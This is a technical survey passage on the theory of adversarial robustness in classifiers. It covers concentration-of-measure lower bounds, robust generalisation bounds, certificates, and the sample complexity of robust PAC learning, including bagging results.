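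Reducing errors on noisy images is difficult. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The link to noise doesn't extend to every kind of image corruption. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images, but under the most severe change of contrast it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

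### Theorems for wider classes of data

A similar calculation applies to uniformly random n-bit strings when the attacker can flip bits. The sets that grow most slowly are now balls, such as all strings with at most k ones. The number of ones in a random string has standard deviation √n/2, so 2.33 standard deviations correspond to about 1.17√n flips. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for large n, 1.17√n flips raise the error-region risk of any classifier from 1% to at least 50%, and 2.34√n flips raise it to 99%. With 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips, so for half of the strings, changing 1.2% of the bits is enough to produce a misclassified string.

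*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result to any concentrated distribution. Suppose that all but a fraction α of inputs lie within distance b of any set with at least half of the probability, and that the error set E has probability greater than α. If fewer than half of all inputs lay within b of E, the rest would form a set A with more than half of the probability, so all but a fraction α of inputs would lie within b of A. But no point of E is within b of A, so E would have probability at most α, a contradiction. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within b of E, and by concentration all but a fraction α lie within about 2b of E.

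This argument covers product distributions, in which the features are independent but can have different distributions. An attacker has to change only on the order of √n of the n features. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that attackers can find such changes in polynomial time if the initial error rate is not negligible. For product distributions, the difficulty of finding these changes therefore gives no general protection.

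The same argument applies to the training sample, because an i.i.d. sample of m examples is a draw from a product distribution, with each example as one feature. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that if a bad outcome, such as an error on a chosen test input, already has a small but non-negligible probability, an attacker can make it almost certain by replacing √m of the examples, up to logarithmic factors. The replacements can all have correct labels.

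Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proves a similar theorem for each class of inputs separately. His condition, called a transport inequality, holds for Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on spheres and many other smooth distributions. It assigns each class a noise level σ. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of a class, its accuracy under attack starts to fall rapidly by the time the attacker can move inputs by

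σ√(2 ln(1/μ))

At twice this distance, accuracy under attack is at most μ. With σ = 1 and μ = 1%, the two distances are about 3.0 and 6.1, compared with 2.3 and 4.7 from the exact Gaussian formula.

Dohmatob also gives an L∞ version, which divides these distances by the square root of the number of features, but it fails for some classifiers. Suppose a class has 3,072 independent standard Gaussian features, and the classifier errs on it exactly when the first feature exceeds 2.33. Its error rate is 1%. According to the L∞ version, changing each feature by 0.11 should reduce the classifier's accuracy to 1% or less. But only the first feature affects whether the classifier errs, and changing it by 0.11 raises the error rate to about 1.3%.

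Other theorems do not require any initial error. Fawzi and colleagues assume that a smooth generator turns a Gaussian vector with d coordinates into an image. If moving the vector by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, and no predicted class has more than half of the probability, then at least 83% of generated images lie within 2L of another generated image that the classifier labels differently. If the images are scaled to the same average length as the vectors, about √d, a distance of 2L is small compared with that length whenever L is much smaller than √d. The relevant dimension is therefore that of the vector, which can be far below the number of pixels.

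Their theorem applies to any function that labels images, including human vision. It assumes that a smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can describe the images. They conclude that this assumption is false for natural images if small changes do not alter human judgements.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that each image is a point in a cube. Let U be the highest density of a class relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, a random image is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of a different prediction, with probability at least

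1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

If the class is uniform over the cube, U = 1 and the probability is already 99.97% at ε = 1, although the cube's diagonal is 55 long in 3,072 dimensions. But if each pixel of a class varies uniformly over half of its range, U is 2^3072, and the bound gives no information until ε reaches about 18, a third of the diagonal.

The theorems differ in what counts as a successful attack, and this determines whether a perfect classifier can escape them:

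| Result | Data | New prediction must differ from | Can a perfect classifier escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two spheres | True label of the new input | Yes |
| Diochnos and colleagues | Uniform bit strings | True label of the new input | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | True label of the new input | Yes |
| Dohmatob | Classes that satisfy a transport inequality | Original label | Yes, if it gives each class's label wherever that class can occur |
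| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of a Gaussian vector | Old prediction | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes of bounded density | Original label | No |

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) draws a similar distinction between bounds that follow from test error and bounds that hold for every classifier. A bound that covers perfect classifiers limits how stable predictions can be, but a prediction that changes with the input may still be correct. The perfect threshold classifier on the interval has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.10 for this reason. When attackers change images without changing what people see, such a bound can explain the resulting errors only if its assumptions about the data hold for those images.

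### Whether real images are concentrated

High dimension alone does not make a data set concentrated. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles all L2 distances between images. They prove that the smallest change able to fool every classifier also doubles, so it stays the same relative to the image's L2 norm. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, and they attribute this to weak training. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling.

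CIFAR-10 images have about as many dimensions as MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images vary in more complicated ways, so they are less tightly packed and U is smaller. This explanation fits their theorem, but they cannot compute U for real images. A harder learning problem could also make networks more vulnerable.

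Dohmatob tested an MNIST network with 98% accuracy. As the permitted change to each pixel grew, the network's accuracy under attack fell slowly at first and then sharply, as in his simulations with Gaussian data. He suggests that the MNIST data may also be concentrated. One vulnerable network is weak evidence for this, because concentration would make every classifier with a similar error rate vulnerable.

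Gilmer and colleagues found direct evidence against concentration on MNIST. They took the direction in which the images vary most and placed a flat boundary across it, so that 1% of training images lay beyond it. On test images, this half-space again contained 1%, and the average distance to it was 6.59. The comparison with trained networks shows how much room the geometry leaves:

| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Average L2 distance to nearest error |
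|---|---|---|
| Constructed half-space | 1.0% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The distances for the networks come from attacks, so the true distances may be smaller. The adversarially trained network makes twice as many errors as the ordinary one, but its errors are nearly four times as far away. On the spheres, networks could move their errors away only by making fewer of them. The position of the errors matters much more on MNIST because the data vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, whereas a sphere looks the same in every direction.

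Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with measurements on CIFAR-10, modelling the data with a generator that takes 100-dimensional vectors as input. The bound implies that attackers can change any classifier's prediction on a quarter of the images with a perturbation of at most 10% of the typical image length. In the measurements, 0.02% was enough for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The bound is correct under the model, but it is 500 times the first measured value and 50 times the second.

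Some of this gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness, and some comes from perturbed images that the generator can't produce. When attacks were restricted to images it can produce, fooling the ordinary network took a change of 0.6%, and fooling the adversarially trained one took 0.8%. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a defender replaces each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it, an unrestricted attack needs a change at least half as large as a restricted attack needed on the original network. The geometry therefore doesn't make failure at 0.02% inevitable for an ordinary network.

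Other researchers try to measure concentration from the images themselves. They look for the set with the fewest images in or near it, among all sets that contain at least a given share of the images. The share of images neither in this set nor near it is what *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) calls the intrinsic robustness of the problem. This is the highest robustness that a classifier can reach if its error rate is at least the given share.

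A finite sample makes this search unreliable unless the sets are simple. Otherwise, we could choose 1% of the sampled images as the error set, even though the true probability of those points is close to zero. Gilmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their half-space on training images and measuring it on test images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give a method for estimating concentration under L2 and L∞ perturbations and prove that its estimates converge to the true value. As with uniform convergence, the measured and true probabilities must be close for every set in the search. They must also be close for every set with its margin added, and adding a margin can make a simple set complicated.

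If the search finds a set that lies far from most images, concentration can't explain why a network with the same error rate has errors much closer to them. The MNIST half-space is one such set, but it is not the error set of any trained classifier, and a learner might be unable to produce one like it. Gilmer and colleagues propose considering only error sets that could arise from a classifier's decision boundary. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) instead restricts the search according to how uncertain the labels of the images in a set are.

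Isoperimetric arguments can also work without assuming that images are concentrated. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies one to the set of all rotations of a d-dimensional space. It proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights, any fixed number of layers and any width. Daniely and Shacham had earlier shown that they exist for fully connected networks whose layers become narrower, and that gradient descent finds them. Both results are about untrained networks, so they do not explain why the trained MNIST network has errors at a distance of 1.3 when the data would allow 6.59.

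## Generalisation bounds for the worst-case loss

The geometry of the MNIST data allows classifiers whose errors lie much further from natural digits than those of an ordinary network. A learner searching for one can check candidates only on the training sample. Adversarial training lowers the adversarial error on that sample, but this helps on new inputs only if the adversarial risk measured on the sample is close to the true adversarial risk.

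Learning theorists bound the gap between training risk and true risk under attack by keeping the i.i.d. sample and replacing the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss over U(x). For a finite class, nothing else in the proof changes, so the 95% margin for a million classifiers and 10,000 examples is again 3.0 percentage points. Enlarging U(x) can raise the risk but doesn't change this margin.

Infinite classes are harder because the proof has to count patterns of errors, and the new loss can change their number.

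### Counting patterns of errors

On n labelled examples, each classifier in H produces a string of n scores, with a 1 wherever an attacker can succeed and a 0 everywhere else. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which H can produce every possible string. If it is finite, the usual VC bound holds for the adversarial risk with this number in place of the VC dimension.

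Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, credit Cullina and colleagues with proving that the VC dimension of linear classifiers, which is k + 1 for k features, does not increase when an attacker can move inputs within a ball. This is because the attack reduces a given linear classifier's margin by the same amount on every example. The margin is y(w·x + b), where x is the input, w holds the weights, b is a constant and y is the label, +1 or −1. The classifier withstands the attack on an example if its margin there exceeds the reduction.

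Now take k + 2 examples. Their margins depend linearly on only k + 1 numbers, the weights and b, so some linear combination of the margins is zero for every classifier. We can choose its sign so that the coefficients add up to zero or more. The attack lowers every margin by the same amount, so the same combination of the lowered margins is zero or negative. But a classifier that withstood the attack on exactly the examples with positive coefficients would make this combination positive, so no classifier can produce that pattern. In the other direction, k + 1 points can lie so far apart that the attack makes no difference.

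For images with 784 pixels, the dimension is 785. The VC bound given earlier then adds 56 percentage points to the measured risk with 60,000 examples and 17 points with a million. These numbers are the same for standard and adversarial risk. As Yin and colleagues observe, the result therefore doesn't explain why robust generalisation seems harder in practice.

For other classes, the adversarial VC dimension can be larger or smaller than the ordinary one. If an attacker can turn any input into any other, every classifier that uses both labels fails on every example. Only the two constant classifiers produce other patterns of errors, so the adversarial VC dimension is at most 1, however large the ordinary one is.

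The opposite case needs a more artificial class. Suppose there are three natural inputs, all with label 0, and eight classifiers, one for each subset of the three. Around each natural input are eight points, one for each classifier, that an attacker can reach only from that input. Each classifier outputs 1 at its own point around each input in its subset, and 0 everywhere else. At most one classifier outputs 1 at any given point, so the class cannot label two points in all four ways, and its VC dimension is 1. But an attacker can fool each classifier on exactly the inputs in its subset. All eight patterns of fooled and unfooled inputs therefore occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 3.

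The same construction works with any number of inputs. Combining all these classes gives a class with VC dimension 1 and infinite adversarial VC dimension. Uniform convergence fails for this class, but other methods can still learn it robustly.

### The margin of a linear classifier

The VC dimension ignores the size of the weights. Rademacher complexity takes it into account by measuring how well a class can fit random noise. Flip a fair coin for each training example to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the classifier whose losses match the signs best. The complexity is the average of this best match over all coin flips:

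Rad = E[ max over f in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

A single classifier has complexity 0, because its losses can't follow the coins. A class that can produce every string of scores has complexity 1/2. Yin and colleagues put the adversarial loss into a standard theorem and obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in H:

R_adv(f) ≤ R̂_adv(f) + 2 Rad + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The bound is useless when the Rademacher complexity, Rad, is 1/2. The largest generalisation gap in the class is at least of the order of Rad, so a bound that holds for every classifier at once can't be much tighter.

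For linear classifiers we can calculate the effect of an attack exactly. Leave out the constant b, and let the attacker change every feature by up to ε. The change to feature j that hurts most lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|, and the attacker can make all these changes together. The smallest margin in U(x) is therefore

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. Suggala and colleagues' classifier with a million tiny weights fails for this reason, since the weights have a large sum even though each one is negligible.

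If the L2 norm of the weights is at most W, their L1 norm can be as large as W√k, which happens when all k weights have the same size. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, prove that the complexity of the attacked margins is at most

Rad + εW√k / (2√n)

where Rad is now the complexity of the ordinary margins. The extra term shrinks with n because the attack lowers every margin by the same amount, so the coin flips largely cancel. A matching lower bound, which Yin and colleagues had proved for this kind of attack, shows that the factor √k is unavoidable. It disappears if we limit the L1 norm of the weights instead. In general, if the attack has a limited Lr norm and the weights a limited Lp norm, the factor is k^(1 − 1/r − 1/p) when this exponent is positive, and 1 otherwise. An L2 attack on weights with a limited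 L2 norm therefore brings in no extra dependence on dimension.

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the gap between measured and true adversarial risk grew with the number of features, and penalising the L1 norm of the weights reduced adversarial error on new data. But the factor √k alone is a poor guide to how much harder robust learning is. Suppose there are two classes of images the size of CIFAR-10's, with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 whose root mean square is 0.5. A typical image has length 28, and the ordinary complexity is about 28W/√n. An attack with ε = 8/255, a common radius for CIFAR-10, adds at most 0.87W/√n to this, or about 3%. The ordinary complexity also grows with √k, because images with more pixels have greater length.

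The attack affects the bound more through the measured risk. In the margin version of the bound, the adversarial risk is at most the share of training examples whose margin under attack is below a chosen level ρ, plus 2/ρ times the complexity, plus the small confidence term. With 50,000 images, keeping the complexity term below 10 percentage points requires ρ to be at least 2.6W. The first term is then small only if almost every training image lies at an L2 distance of at least 2.6 from the boundary, even after the attack. This distance is 9% of the L2 norm of a typical image. The bound is therefore informative only if a flat boundary separates the classes by a wide margin.

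Neural networks have no such formula for the smallest margin. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with a larger quantity that is easier to compute, and bound that quantity. Their bound does not depend explicitly on the dimension if the first layer's weights have a limited L1 norm. Awasthi and colleagues object that a bound on a substitute may give little information about the original loss. They bound the adversarial loss directly, also for one hidden layer, but their general bound depends on the number of features. For deep networks, another approach is to analyse the training procedure instead of the whole class of networks.

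### Stability and robust overfitting

A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting model's loss on any input. Stability limits overfitting because the model would do almost as well on a training example if it hadn't trained on it. If the replacement changes the expected loss by at most s, the expected gap between measured and true risk is at most s.

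*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) applies this to stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a training example and moves the weights a small step to lower its loss. The paper compares two runs on data sets that differ in one example. In most steps, both runs use the same example, and if the loss is convex and smooth, such a step doesn't push the two sets of weights apart. They separate only in steps that use the differing example, about one in n.

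The adversarial loss is not smooth, because a tiny change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst. The gradients of the two runs can then differ by up to 2L′ε even if their weights are almost equal, where L′ measures how fast the gradient changes with the input. The runs can therefore drift apart at every step. If L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, Xiao and colleagues' theorem for convex losses is

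expected gap ≤ (2LL′ε + 2L²/n) × (sum of all step sizes)

The losses of neural networks are not convex. A second theorem covers them if the loss lies between 0 and B, its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the weights change, and step t has size at most 1/(βt). After T steps,

expected gap ≤ [ βB + (2L² + 2LL′εn)T ] / ( β(n − 1) )

Both theorems assume that the unattacked loss is smooth, which is not strictly true for networks with the popular ReLU activation. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that the loss is nearly smooth for very large networks.

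In both bounds, the term with ε does not shrink as the training set grows. At a step size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, this term in the convex bound exceeds 1 after about 1,600 steps, even if L and L′ are both 1. With batches of 128 images, that is four passes over CIFAR-10, while adversarial training often takes a hundred or more. The bounds therefore give no useful number for a real network, but they are useful for predicting how the gap changes with ε and the length of training.

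That prediction concerns robust overfitting, which Xiao and colleagues discuss, citing Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020). After a certain point in adversarial training, the error on attacked training images keeps falling while the error on attacked test images rises. This rarely happens in standard training. Xiao and colleagues observed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers, from around the 100th pass over the data. They also observed it on ImageNet when they trained an already robust network for 50 more passes.

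Their explanation is that training longer reduces the error left by incomplete optimisation but increases the bound on the gap. The sum of the two is smallest at an intermediate number of steps, which is lower for larger ε. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' experiments with a fixed step size, in which they varied ε from 2 to 10 on the 255-point pixel scale and accuracy on attacked test images fell faster at larger values. In the theory, averaging the weights over the course of training also halves the bound on the gap.

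A growing upper bound doesn't prove that the gap must grow. The explanation also fits poorly with the runs where overfitting began around the 100th pass. The step size dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 at that point, and because the bound depends on the sum of the step sizes, it should have started to grow ten times more slowly just when the test results got worse.

The bounds on the gap allow the true risk to rise while the measured risk falls, so robust overfitting doesn't contradict them. The practical remedy is to stop training early and keep the version of the network that does best under attack on a separate validation set. With 10,000 validation images and a fixed attack, choosing among 200 saved versions widens the two-sided 95% margin from 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

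### Averaging over classifiers and perturbations

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid using the size of the class in another way. They apply to a weighted vote of many classifiers, and their penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P₀) between the learned weights Q and weights P₀ chosen independently of the sample. The divergence is zero when Q = P₀.

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, also replace the worst perturbation with a random one. For each example, a fixed procedure draws perturbations at random from a distribution that may depend on the example. Let r be the average error of a single voter on perturbed inputs, where Q determines how much each voter counts, and let r̂ be the same average on n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all weights Q at once,

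r ≤ r̂ + √( [KL(Q‖P₀) + ln((n + 1)/δ)] / (2n) )

When the vote is wrong, voters with at least half of the weight are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most 2r. Drawing a hundred perturbations of each example doesn't tighten the bound, because all hundred depend on the same original example.

With 5,000 examples and unchanged weights, the added term is 3.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Viallard and colleagues use a tighter version and report informative values for votes of small decision trees. The table shows their results for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with perturbations of L2 norm up to about 1. They generate the random perturbations by running projected gradient descent against the vote with its initial weights, then adding a little noise.

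| Training | Error, random perturbations | Bound | Error, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% |
| With uniform noise | 15.1% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |

The bound applies to an average over perturbations, which can't exceed the adversarial risk and may be far below it. The 6.5% figure therefore doesn't guarantee robustness against an attacker who picks the worst perturbation. Viallard and colleagues prove that the gap between the average and the adversarial risk is at most a total variation distance between randomly perturbed and optimally attacked examples, but this distance can be close to 1 when random perturbations rarely match the worst ones.

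They also bound the probability that at least one of a hundred random perturbations succeeds, which is closer to the adversarial risk. For the adversarially trained vote, this bound is 14.3% when each tree answers yes or no and 139% when the trees give graded answers, although the measured errors are about the same.

### Counting the examples that matter

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* gives upper and lower bounds on the adversarial risk without using test data. Its main example is support vector regression, which predicts a band of values for a numerical output and makes an error when the true value falls outside the band. The method uses the adversarial complexity s, which is the number of training examples that touch the edge of the band in training or that some permitted alteration can move outside it.

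We can see why s is informative by imagining that we draw one more example from P and train on all N + 1. If the new example is not among those that count, removing it leaves the band unchanged, and the band contains all the new example's permitted alterations. So the band trained on the other N examples can fail on the new one only if the new one counts. Each of the N + 1 examples is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of this is about s/N. Building on this argument, the theorem gives an interval around s/N that contains the adversarial risk with a chosen confidence, under a mild condition on the distribution of outputs.

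The method gave informative limits on flight data from a remotely piloted NASA model aircraft. Two bands predicted the lift coefficient from 1,350 training examples, and the attack set described how far measurements typically deviate from one flight to another. For the band trained without perturbations, s was 108, and the adversarial risk lay between 4.8% and 12.0% at 99.99% confidence. Training with 15 perturbed copies of each example reduced s to 14 and the limits to 0.2% and 2.9%, while making the band only 18% wider. Rough estimates of the risk from four other flights, 7.6% and 1.4% respectively, fell within these limits.

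The argument depends on being able to remove an example without changing the result. This is possible for the convex optimisation problems the theorem covers, including several support vector methods. Training a deep network is not a convex problem, and removing one image can change every weight a little, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Attacks and certificates

Bounds on adversarial risk itself start from the adversarial risk on the training sample, which is usually unknown for a neural network. Awasthi and colleagues cite a proof that checking a given model at a single input is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in all cases. An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on the training-sample risk, so adding a generalisation term to it does not give an upper bound on the true risk.

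The undefended vote in the table seems to be such a case. Random perturbations caused more errors than the direct attack, 26.3% compared with 24.5%. Unless the added noise pushed some images outside the permitted ball, the direct attack failed to find some alterations that cause errors.

A certificate is a proof that no permitted alteration of an input changes the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier, the margin calculation gives both the best attack and a certificate. For networks, Yin and colleagues describe methods based on linear and semidefinite programming, which replace the set of outputs that the network can produce on U(x) with a larger set that is easier to search. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the input is safe. The input may still be safe if the set does contain one, because the network may be unable to produce that answer. Viallard and colleagues mention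 this overestimation as a limitation of such methods, along with the difficulty of applying them to large networks.

Gaussian noise gives another kind of certificate, which Viallard and colleagues attribute to Cohen and colleagues. The classifier labels many copies of the input, each with added noise of standard deviation σ, and takes a majority vote. If a share q of the copies, more than half, get the same label, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on distinguishing two distributions, guarantees that moving the input by less than σΦ⁻¹(q) in L2 distance can't change the majority label. With σ = 0.25 and q = 99%, this distance is 0.58. Because q is estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

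On a held-out test set, an attack and a certificate bound the adversarial risk from below and above, respectively. Suppose an attack fools a network on 53% of 10,000 test images and a certificate covers 30% of the images, all correctly classified. The adversarial risk on the test set then lies between 53% and 70%, and with 95% confidence the true risk lies between 51.6% and 71.4%. A larger test set would narrow only the statistical margins. Reducing the 17% of images that are neither fooled nor certified requires a better attack or a better certificate.

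### Attacks outside the perturbation set

Certificates and bounds hold for the perturbation set U(x) in their formulas, and a classifier that is robust within one set can be weak in another. For example, two linear classifiers with 3,072 features can both have weights with L2 norm 1, even though one puts all its weight on a single feature and the other gives every feature a weight of 0.018.

| Attack | Margin lost, single feature | Margin lost, equal weights |
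|---|---|---|
| Every feature changes by up to 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 |
| Total change of up to 1 over all features | 1 | 0.018 |

Limiting the L1 norm of the weights helps against the attack in the first row, but it favours classifiers with a few large weights, which the second attack hurts most. The MNIST model that resisted L∞ attacks but failed under L1 attacks shows that networks can have the same problem.

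The theorem in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* allows one set of perturbations for training and another for the assessment. For example, it gives upper and lower bounds for the band trained on unaltered flight data under an attack not used in training. If the training perturbations extend beyond the set under assessment, only the upper bound holds.

An engineer can also enlarge the assessed set step by step to see where the risk starts to rise sharply. If the engineer fixes a list of a hundred sets in advance and assesses each at 99.99% confidence, all hundred assessments are valid together with at least 99% confidence. None of these limits applies to an attacker who uses an alteration outside every set on the list.

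## How many examples robust learning needs for any distribution

Uniform convergence can fail for the adversarial risk even when the VC dimension is 1, so the usual justification for robust empirical risk minimisation no longer holds. A different learner might still succeed, and two preprints from 2026 show how many examples it needs.

### Robust PAC learning

The learner knows the hypothesis class H and the perturbation set U(x) of every input x. It receives n unaltered pairs drawn independently from an unknown P, and the attacker acts only at test time. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the learner's classifier f must satisfy

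R_adv(f) ≤ R* + ε

where R* is the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier in H. The class is robustly PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, some finite n is enough for every P. In the realisable setting R* is zero, so some classifier in H is right on every permitted alteration of almost every input.

The perturbation set U(x) can have any shape. If it contains only x, the problem is ordinary PAC learning, so no bound that holds for all perturbation sets can be smaller than d/ε (realisable) or d/ε² (agnostic), where d is the VC dimension of H.

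Larger perturbation sets can make robust learning easier. If an attacker can turn any input into any other, only constant classifiers can be robust, so in the realisable setting one example is enough, even for a class of infinite VC dimension.

### A class that no proper learner can learn

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even in the realisable setting and with unlimited data. They start from the kind of class described earlier, in which each classifier is right on all the natural inputs but wrong on some altered inputs that all the other classifiers get right.

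The construction that makes a learner with n examples fail starts with 3n natural inputs that share a label. The class contains only the classifiers that an attacker can fool on exactly n of these inputs. The distribution P is uniform over 2n of the inputs. One classifier in the class can be fooled only on the n inputs that P never produces, so its adversarial risk is zero.

A proper learner must return a classifier that is vulnerable on n inputs, and it needs these to be inputs that P never produces. Its sample contains at most n different inputs. P produces at least half of the remaining inputs, but the sample does not show which ones. If the 2n inputs that P produces are chosen at random, they include on average at least n/2 of the inputs on which the returned classifier is vulnerable. The expected adversarial risk is therefore at least n/2 divided by 2n, or 25%, even if the measured adversarial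 risk is zero.

With more examples, a learner could see all 2n inputs. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine one such class for every n, each with a separate set of inputs. They make each classifier wrong on the natural inputs of every set but its own, so a learner gains nothing by returning a classifier built for another set. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, and for every sample size there is a set of inputs on which proper learning fails.

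An improper learner can easily succeed here by taking a majority vote. At most one of the classifiers built for one set is wrong at any altered input, so the majority vote of any three of them is right on every alteration of every input in that set. The vote is not in the class, because every member of the class has weak points.

The impossibility disappears if every perturbation set U(x) has at most k members, for some fixed k. Robust empirical risk minimisation then needs at most about d log(k)/ε examples in the realisable setting, up to further logarithmic factors, a bound that Montasser attributes to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. Digital images have finite perturbation sets, but an attacker who can change each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels out of 255 has up to 17^3072 options, so the natural logarithm of k is about 8,700. The construction above shows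 that for some classes a proper learner can't avoid the factor log k.

Some researchers use a weaker benchmark, which requires the learner only to do as well as the best classifier in H does against a somewhat larger ball. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a proof by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner that even then, some classes of VC dimension 1 have no successful proper learner.

### The first learner for every class of finite VC dimension

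Montasser and colleagues also prove that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. In the realisable setting, their learner works as follows:

1. Run robust empirical risk minimisation on every group of training examples of a certain size, proportional to d. This gives a finite pool of classifiers.
2. List all the permitted alterations of the training examples, and treat alterations on which every classifier in the pool gives the same answers as one. This makes the list finite.
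3. Choose classifiers from the pool one after another, each time giving more weight to the alterations that earlier choices got wrong. This procedure, called boosting, continues until at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right on each alteration.
4. Keep a random selection of the chosen classifiers, large enough that the majority is still right on every alteration.

Boosting needs a classifier with an error rate below 1/3 for every weighting of the list, and the pool always contains one. If we draw enough alterations at random according to the weights, then with positive probability every classifier in H that is right on all of them has an error rate below 1/3. For such a draw, robust empirical risk minimisation on the corresponding original examples returns a classifier with an error rate below 1/3, because it is right on every alteration of those examples, including the ones drawn.

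The final vote generalises because it depends on only a few training examples, those in the groups that produced the remaining classifiers. If there are k of them, the other n − k examples act as a test set. A vote with adversarial risk above ε makes no errors on this set with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k), and there are at most n^k ways to choose the k examples. The product of these two numbers bounds the probability that any such choice gives a vote with risk above ε and no errors on the other examples. So, with high probability, the adversarial risk of the final vote is at most about k ln(n)/(n − k).

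The size of k depends on how many classifiers remain after step 4, which depends on the dual VC dimension d* of the class. This is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped, so it is the largest number of classifiers in H for which every possible combination of answers occurs at some input. Step 4 draws a random sample of classifiers, and their vote must stay close to the full vote at every input at once. Uniform convergence, with classifiers as the data, guarantees this if the sample has on the order of d* classifiers. Each classifier depends on about d examples, so k is of order dd*, and the learner needs about dd*/ε examples up to logarithmic factors.

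For linear classifiers d* equals d, and for networks of threshold units it is at most polynomial in d. In general d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 10 that is 2,047, which makes the 2019 bound more than 2,000 times the ordinary d/ε. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the number of examples needed for robust learning could grow linearly with d.

### Linear growth through bagging

The answer came from bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same learning algorithm on many random subsamples and combines the resulting classifiers by majority vote. In August 2026, Montasser proved that bagging with robust empirical risk minimisation needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realisable setting. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof for a slightly different kind of bagging, along with an optimal bound for the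 agnostic setting. The table leaves out constants and confidence terms, as well as logarithmic factors for the 2019 result.

| Result | Year | Realisable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PAC learning | | d/ε | d/ε² |
| Montasser and colleagues | 2019 | dd*/ε | dd*/ε² |
| Montasser | 2026 | d/ε | d log²(d/ε)/ε² |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | 2026 | d/ε | d/ε² |

In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, the learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation on every subset of the n training examples. The resulting 2^n classifiers vote with equal weight. This is the same as tossing a fair coin for each example to decide whether to include it, and averaging over all outcomes.

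### Why at most 60d held-out examples fail

The core of Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realisable case is a leave-one-out test on any n examples for which some classifier in H has no adversarial errors. For each example i, the minimisers of all subsets without i vote, and example i fails if their vote is wrong on some input in U(xᵢ). For each example that fails, let zᵢ be one such input. Let q be the number of examples that fail.

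1. If example i fails, at least half of the subsets without i have a minimiser that is wrong at zᵢ. Half of all subsets leave out i, so these make up at least a quarter of all subsets.
2. The minimiser of a random subset is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the points zᵢ on average. It follows that at least one subset in sixteen has a minimiser that is wrong at q/5 or more of them. With a smaller share g of such subsets, the average would be at most gq + (1 − g)q/5, which is less than q/4.
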